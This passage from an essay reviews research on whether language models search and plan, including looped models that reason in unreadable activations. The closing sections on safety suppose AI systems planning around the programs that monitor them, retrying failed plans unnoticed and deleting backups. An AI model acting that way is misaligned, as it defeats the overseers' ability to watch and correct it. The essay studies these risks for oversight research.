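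It is also evidence for Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that training on varied tasks can produce a system that does its own searching. But the network searches only in Sokoban, though it could handle extra boxes and walls that appeared during play. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a separate network trained on a version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic system can learn to plan in a generic environment.

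### Small transformers trained to search graphs

Any state space is a graph, a set of points joined by links, so a network that could search any graph would have a fairly general ability. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) tried to train small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to do this. Each problem listed the links of a graph, a start and a goal, and the network had to name the next point on a path to the goal.

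The network did badly on longer paths when it was trained on simple random graphs, where the goal was usually only one or two steps away, but became nearly perfect when trained on graphs built to defeat shortcuts. The team worked out how it did this by examining its activations. The network keeps a set of reachable points for every point at once, and each layer merges these sets. If point 3 is reachable from point 1, and point 5 from point 3, the next layer records that point 5 is reachable from point 1. The distance covered can therefore grow exponentially with the number of layers.

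However, the task became harder for the networks to learn as the graphs grew, and adding parameters didn't solve the problem. Letting the networks write out a search step by step made the task easier to learn, but larger graphs remained difficult. A network trained to look up to 12 steps ahead could also look 13 and 14 steps ahead, but no further. Saparov and colleagues conclude that making models bigger will not produce robust search.

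Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell which points are connected as long as no two connected points are more than 3^L steps apart. The network learns the exact method if most of its training graphs are within this limit, but learns a rule of thumb based on how many links each point has if most are beyond it. Saparov and colleagues' main experiment used six layers, for which the limit is 729 steps, and graphs with at most 41 points, so a lack of depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation for their networks' difficulty.

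In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues trained small transformers on Apple's four puzzles, one position at a time. The best network solved 81 per cent of Blocks World puzzles larger than those in its training data, but no network solved any River Crossing puzzles. The largest network had 124 million parameters, and the training range contained only 42 Tower of Hanoi puzzles.

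These experiments show that ordinary training can fail to produce general search even when the task is purely search. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, which are much larger and are trained with reinforcement learning as well as on examples. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have since solved problems that seem to require more search than these small networks could do.

### Searching in hidden passes

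A looped model passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. An ordinary language model uses each layer only once per token, so a looped model can do many more steps in a row without writing anything.

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, gave 260 multiple-choice questions to Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. They ran its central block of four layers 30 times, for a total of 124 successive layers including those before and after the block. Huginn can produce an answer after any number of loops, so they could see which answer it favoured at each stage. When asked how starfish are classified, it first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

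Huginn settled on one answer and then switched to another in 32 per cent of cases, and was more accurate in those cases than in the rest. It usually abandoned the wrong answer whose wording was closest to the question. Only 52 per cent of the switches led to the correct answer, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. Cui and Ye call this search and suggest that unfaithful written reasoning may be an incomplete account of a similar hidden process. But each question supplied four answers, so Huginn had to choose among them but not generate any. That is much less than searching for a plan, though the questions covered more than one subject.

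Looped models also take longer on harder problems. To find out why, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, tested four kinds of looped model on Sudoku, mazes, arithmetic puzzles and visual puzzles. They started the same model on the same problem from slightly different internal states. On hard problems, a tiny change in the starting state could make the model take many times longer to settle on an answer. The slow runs lingered near answers that were almost right, such as Sudoku grids with a repeated digit or routes that ended in a dead end.

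To see how this develops, the team trained a small looped model to solve equations with eight unknowns, each of which could be 0, 1 or 2, giving 6,561 possible answers. Early in training, the model settled on the nearest candidate, which was usually wrong. After about 150,000 training steps, it still slowed down near wrong candidates but then moved on, and its accuracy rose abruptly.

This looks like a solver that holds a complete draft and keeps repairing it. Lai and colleagues say that such slowdowns are inevitable in modern AI models, which is too strong a conclusion from a few mostly small models trained for particular tasks. If these networks search, they don't seem to use the same procedure for every task. A looped network in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) refined its Sudoku answers gradually, but on mazes it made one large correction and then small adjustments. According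 to *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026), looped networks solve most mazes and easy Sudokus in the first few passes.

### OpenAI's Astra

Looping became a public issue in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used it, under the name "recurrent depth", in its Astra model. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, Fortune, 2026) reported that OpenAI applied it to only part of the network. OpenAI's researchers said they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch article in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worries that later models could reason "entirely or almost entirely in latent space", in activations that nobody can read as text.

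The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka thinks some of the alarm is misplaced. Reusing layers doesn't stop a model from writing out its reasoning. A looped model may need fewer written steps because it does more computation before each token, but the same may be true of a model that is simply larger.

Raschka's point applies to Apple's study as well. If a model can do more of its searching before it writes each token, short written reasoning is no longer good evidence that it searched less, and orderly text doesn't reliably show the order in which it searched. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that Astra already seems to do less of its thinking in writing. But Astra still relies on its earlier reasoning, since it scored lower on ARC Prize's games without it. Researchers would need to examine Astra's activations to find out how much it searches between tokens, as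 Cui and Ye did with Huginn, but outsiders don't have access to those activations.

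## What uneven failure can prove, and what follows for the argument about goal-directed AI

Outsiders mostly have to judge the strongest models by what they solve and what they get wrong. Inferring from the collapse that the models lack general search requires assuming that such an ability would have worked on Apple's puzzles as it does elsewhere. Psychologists who study infants and animals can't ask their subjects what they know either, and they have learned to be careful with such assumptions.

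### Having an ability and showing it

Cognitive scientists separate competence, the knowledge or capacity a system has, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", but an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin usually doesn't know Mandarin. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks researchers to draw this distinction for machines too.

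His best example is that babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists show them an object floating in mid-air, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface, so they expect unsupported things to fall. Perhaps they drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison fair. Researchers can impose human limits on the machine, impose the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. He and a colleague tried the second with an image classifier that had given a pattern of noisy bars the absurd-looking label "crossword puzzle". The classifier could only choose from a fixed set of labels. When people had to choose from some of the same labels, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

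In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions and list three kinds of obstacle that can hide it. All three have counterparts in the evidence on puzzles.

- A test may demand something besides the ability in question. Language models often do better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones when researchers compare the probabilities the model gives them than when they ask it which sentence is better. If the ability in question is search, writing out 1,023 moves without a slip is an extra demand of this kind.
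- A model may not get to do enough computation. The same model can fail a problem with a short chain of thought and solve it with a longer one.
- Another process in the network may interfere. One small network learned a general method for a type of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier kept spoiling its results on new problems until further training removed them. The chess network that found a winning sacrifice and then played a safer move is a similar case.

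These obstacles don't excuse every failure. Millière and Rathkopf count a failure against an ability if the part of the system that went wrong also explains the system's successes. By this standard, miscopying a long row of checkers is not a failure of search, but misjudging which actors and agents may share a river bank is, because checking options against the rules is part of searching. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure on River Crossing is therefore harder to excuse than its failure on the Tower of Hanoi.

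### When people fail the same test

Neither Apple's team nor Marcus nor Chan tested people on the puzzles, though Marcus and Chan both expect people to make mistakes on the long ones. To have an even chance of finishing eight disks, someone working without paper could average no more than about one mistake in 370 moves. For ten disks, the limit is about one in 1,500. At five seconds a move, the ten-disk puzzle takes 85 minutes, and the person has to remember where every disk is the whole time.

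*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested people on much shorter tasks. Four people answered each of 315 simple questions, which typically took about a minute, using pen and paper or a plain scratchpad but no calculator, web search or AI. They answered 80.3 per cent correctly overall, and 90.8 per cent on the 136 questions kept for the final test. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because the team kept only questions that at least three of the four people had answered correctly. On one question, three of the four people left out or added a letter when they listed the capital letters in a sentence, but this doesn't show that they can't recognise a capital letter.

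If people get one in ten such questions wrong, an hour and a half of perfect disk moves is a lot to expect even from someone who fully understands the puzzle. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions the habit of discounting such slips in people while counting them against models. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the underlying bias "anthropofabulation", or judging machines against an inflated picture of human ability. According to *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, critics of AI rarely examine how researchers choose and score the human side of the comparison.

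The comparison with humans proves less than some of Apple's critics want it to. People who can search can still fail a long Tower of Hanoi, but that doesn't show that the models fail for the same reason. A different, smaller puzzle would show whether a person who lost track of the disks can search, and the same test would work for a model.

### Failures that would count

A sceptic can fairly complain that if every failure has an excuse, nobody can show that a model lacks an ability. Firestone's answer is to remove the excuse and test again. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing doesn't require a human vocal tract, his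 failure is good evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone also gives an example from machines, in which researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge relations between simple shapes. The networks learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but were at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. The networks and people had the same two labels to choose from, and the researchers had ruled out blurred vision as the cause. Firestone concludes that this difference between the networks and people is fundamental.

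Researchers could test search in the same way, with a new puzzle that has a short answer. They should first check that the model can judge single moves correctly, and that it can write out a solution of the required length when given the strategy. Suppose a model passes both checks and has plenty of tokens left, but finds a solution hardly more often than a player making random legal moves. It has then failed at search, because the other explanations have been ruled out. If it fails like this on several unrelated kinds of puzzle, it doesn't have general search in any useful sense.

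DeepSeek-R1's failure on every Sokoban and Floortile problem with random names comes fairly close to a failure of this kind. It would be stronger evidence if a separate test showed that R1 could judge single moves under those names. Claude's failure on River Crossing is a weaker example, because the puzzle was not new and Claude would probably have failed a test on single moves.

### How far a failure should move belief

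The weight of a failure depends on how much more likely it is if the model lacks general search than if the model has it. Bayes' rule puts this in numbers. The new odds that a model lacks general search are the old odds multiplied by

(chance of the result without general search) / (chance of the result with it).

The figures in the table are invented for illustration. They compare a model that has no general search with a limited searcher, which searches but makes mistakes and runs out of room. The reader starts by giving each possibility a 50 per cent probability.

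| Result | Chance without general search | Chance for a limited searcher | Belief that general search is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks | 99% | 95% | 50% → 51% |
| Fails a short, solvable, unfamiliar puzzle | 90% | 30% | 50% → 75% |
| Solves a short, solvable, unfamiliar puzzle | 10% | 70% | 50% → 12.5% |

The 95 per cent is roughly how often a solver would fail at ten disks if it knew the procedure but got three moves in a thousand wrong. Since models with and without general search nearly always fail at ten disks, the failure is almost no evidence about which kind we have. The short puzzle is more informative, especially if the model solves it. A sceptic who is 80 per cent sure that the model lacks general search would go to 81 after the Tower of Hanoi failure and 92 after a failure on the short puzzle, but down to 36 after a success on it.

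The figures in the last row depend heavily on the puzzle being new. If it resembles problems in the training data closely enough that stored routines would solve it half the time, a success lowers the undecided reader's belief only from 50 to 42 per cent. That is why Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on River Crossing with three pairs is weak evidence.

Failures on different puzzles are stronger evidence than repeated failures on the same one. Apple collected 25 answers at each puzzle size, but whatever caused the first failure probably caused most of the others, so the answers don't count as 25 separate pieces of evidence. Failures on two unrelated short puzzles would be closer to independent, and together they would raise the undecided reader's confidence that the models lack general search to 90 per cent.

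### A hard result in mathematics

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take each point in space to another using formulas made of sums and products. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map has an inverse near that point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether the whole map always has a polynomial inverse if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere.

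Alpöge's map of three-dimensional space has a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it has no inverse, because it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). Checking this takes minutes, but finding the map was much harder. Terence Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the determinant of a map of this kind could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, and all of them have to vanish. The map's three polynomials have only 120 coefficients each to adjust, or 360 in total. Tao thought such a map "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

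Brute force means trying candidates without guidance, so Tao's remark counts only against unguided search. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) shows what a guided search could look like. Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and found it "not at all clear" how Alpöge had come up with the counterexample, so he rebuilt it by hand, making the simplest choice at each step.

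1. If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, none of its components can be a product of simpler polynomials. He therefore fixed one component that is, x + x²y + x³z = x(1 + xy + x²z). Any map with this component and a constant determinant would refute the conjecture.
2. He let the other two components contain z only to the first power, as a + bz and c + dz, where a, b, c and d depend on x and y. The determinant then contains nothing higher than z².
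3. He made the z² term vanish by setting b = u³ and d = xu², and for u he took the simple expression 1 + λxy.
4. He made the z term vanish with the simplest a and c that would work. Only three unknown numbers remained.
5. He solved for those three, with λ = −2/3, and the determinant came out as −1/9 everywhere.

The result is Alpöge's map, apart from a change of coordinates. The method closely matches John Wentworth's description of search, in which a solver handles the tightest constraints first and works with fragments of plans. But van den Essen chose his first component after looking at Alpöge's. He shows that ordinary heuristics lead to the answer, but not that Fable used them.

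It is also unclear how much of the searching people did. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. In The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that finding the counterexample took more than a one-line prompt. Still, no training example can have contained the answer, so someone or something had to search for it, and Fable evidently did a good part of that search.

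### Easy questions that models miss

The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* look trivial beside the Jacobian conjecture. In one, the model has to count how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and arranged them in 136 groups, each with one original question and three close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The same models averaged 85.8 per cent on a stricter score, the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each.

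These mistakes tend to recur on the same questions. If they were random, a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, got 97.8 per cent on a single try and 97.5 per cent when it had to answer the same question correctly four times, so it fails the same few questions nearly every time. But failing one question hardly predicts failing its variants. When one of the 12 best models failed a question in a group of four variants, it usually answered the other three correctly on all six tries. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

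A missing ability should affect all four versions of a question, so these failures look more like trouble with particular pictures or wordings. They are also the best reason to distrust a conclusion drawn from one puzzle. A tester who used only the troublesome version would report that nearly every model lacks an ability it demonstrates on the other three.

Most of the exam has little to do with search. Misread pictures account for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and search cannot lead a model to the right answer if it has misread the picture. The best models also beat the people tested on a single try, but nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 answers right.

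### General search, narrow skills or both

A large collection of narrow skills easily explains the unevenness, since models would do well where training gave them a suitable routine and badly elsewhere. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise. But narrow skills alone don't easily explain the best models' scores on games they had to work out for themselves, or the Jacobian counterexample. They could explain these results if the skills combined freely to suit a new goal and the model tested the combinations, but then the collection would be doing what general search does.

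General search alone doesn't explain the pattern either. A solver that worked only from the rules would perform equally well whether or not a puzzle used familiar names, but R1's performance depended heavily on whether the names were familiar.

The remaining possibility is a general process of proposing and checking that depends on many specialised skills, some of them poor. A model that works this way should gain most from extra reasoning on tasks where it can check its own work in text. Kelly and colleagues found this pattern in Gemini 4 Carbon. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score on mathematical and algorithmic questions from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent, but its score on questions about pictures only rose from 66.8 to 69.9. A reliable checker should also help where the model's own checking is weak, and GPT-5.2 solved far more pencil puzzles when the board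 reported broken rules.

This mixed account seems the most plausible of the three, but it is the easiest to fit to any result after the fact. Its supporters should predict in advance on which tasks models will do better with more reasoning, and on which they will do better only with a better checker.

### What the collapse can do to the safety argument

The safety argument links strong problem-solving to general search, and general search to consequentialist cognition. Yudkowsky would predict that a model that can't search can't solve hard problems either, so such a model is no objection to the argument. Anyone who uses the collapse against the argument therefore has to grant that reasoning models are strong problem-solvers, which many people who welcomed Apple's paper were unwilling to do.

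### If general search is absent

If stored routines explain everything the models do, then an AI helped refute an 87-year-old conjecture without general search. In that case, strong problem-solving does not require consequentialist cognition, at least while the model is running.

A defender could reply that the search took place earlier, during training. That supports the weaker claim that something has to search at some point, but it doesn't support the worry about goal-directed AI, because a system that resists its overseers has to find ways around obstacles as they come up. A stored routine can get the system around obstacles like those in its training data, but not new kinds of obstacles.

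Narrow search could still be dangerous, depending on the domain. The Sokoban network plans only in Sokoban, but a network that could plan only in software could still make plans about the computers it runs on and the programs that monitor it. Coding agents are trained heavily on software. So even if a model lacks general search, developers need to know which narrow kinds it has.

### If general search is present but unreliable

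In this case the models are consistent with the safety argument but don't prove it. They solve hard problems and they search, but they might also be able to solve those problems without searching.

Unreliability offers some protection, mainly against long plans that have to work the first time. The protection is much weaker when the system can notice and correct its mistakes, as MAKER did by voting on every move. It is also weak when the system can keep trying. A plan with a one-in-ten chance of working has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, if the failed attempts don't alert anyone.

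Developers can't count on knowing where a model will fail. If a model can answer three versions of a question perfectly and fail the fourth, it may also fail the three versions of a dangerous task that a developer tests and succeed at one the developer didn't test.

Poor search can be dangerous even when the goal is harmless. An agent that misjudged a rule against deleting backups, as Claude misjudged the rule in River Crossing, could do serious damage while trying to do what its user asked.

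### If tools and software supply the search

The safety claim may hold for a whole system but not for the language model inside it. In a search program like the ones o4-mini wrote for River Crossing, the goal is only a test of whether everyone has crossed. Anyone can replace that test with another, so a system's ability to search does not determine what goal it pursues.

Larger systems divide the work in ways that are harder to follow. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated research intern, which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company's researchers often run several coding agents at once. The searching in such a project is probably split among the models themselves, the programs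 they run, and the researchers who decide what to try next.

This case offers more ways to stay in control than the other two. Engineers can read a search program, see which outcome it searches for and limit how long it runs. They cannot yet do any of this reliably with a network's activations. This case also best fits Ngo's suggestion that an AI could be excellent at mathematics without being much inclined to pursue goals, since a planner can stay idle until someone gives it a problem. But this holds only while people decide when the planner runs and what it searches for. A model that can write a search program for a river-crossing puzzle can write one for other purposes, so removing the planner achieves little if the model can still write and run code.
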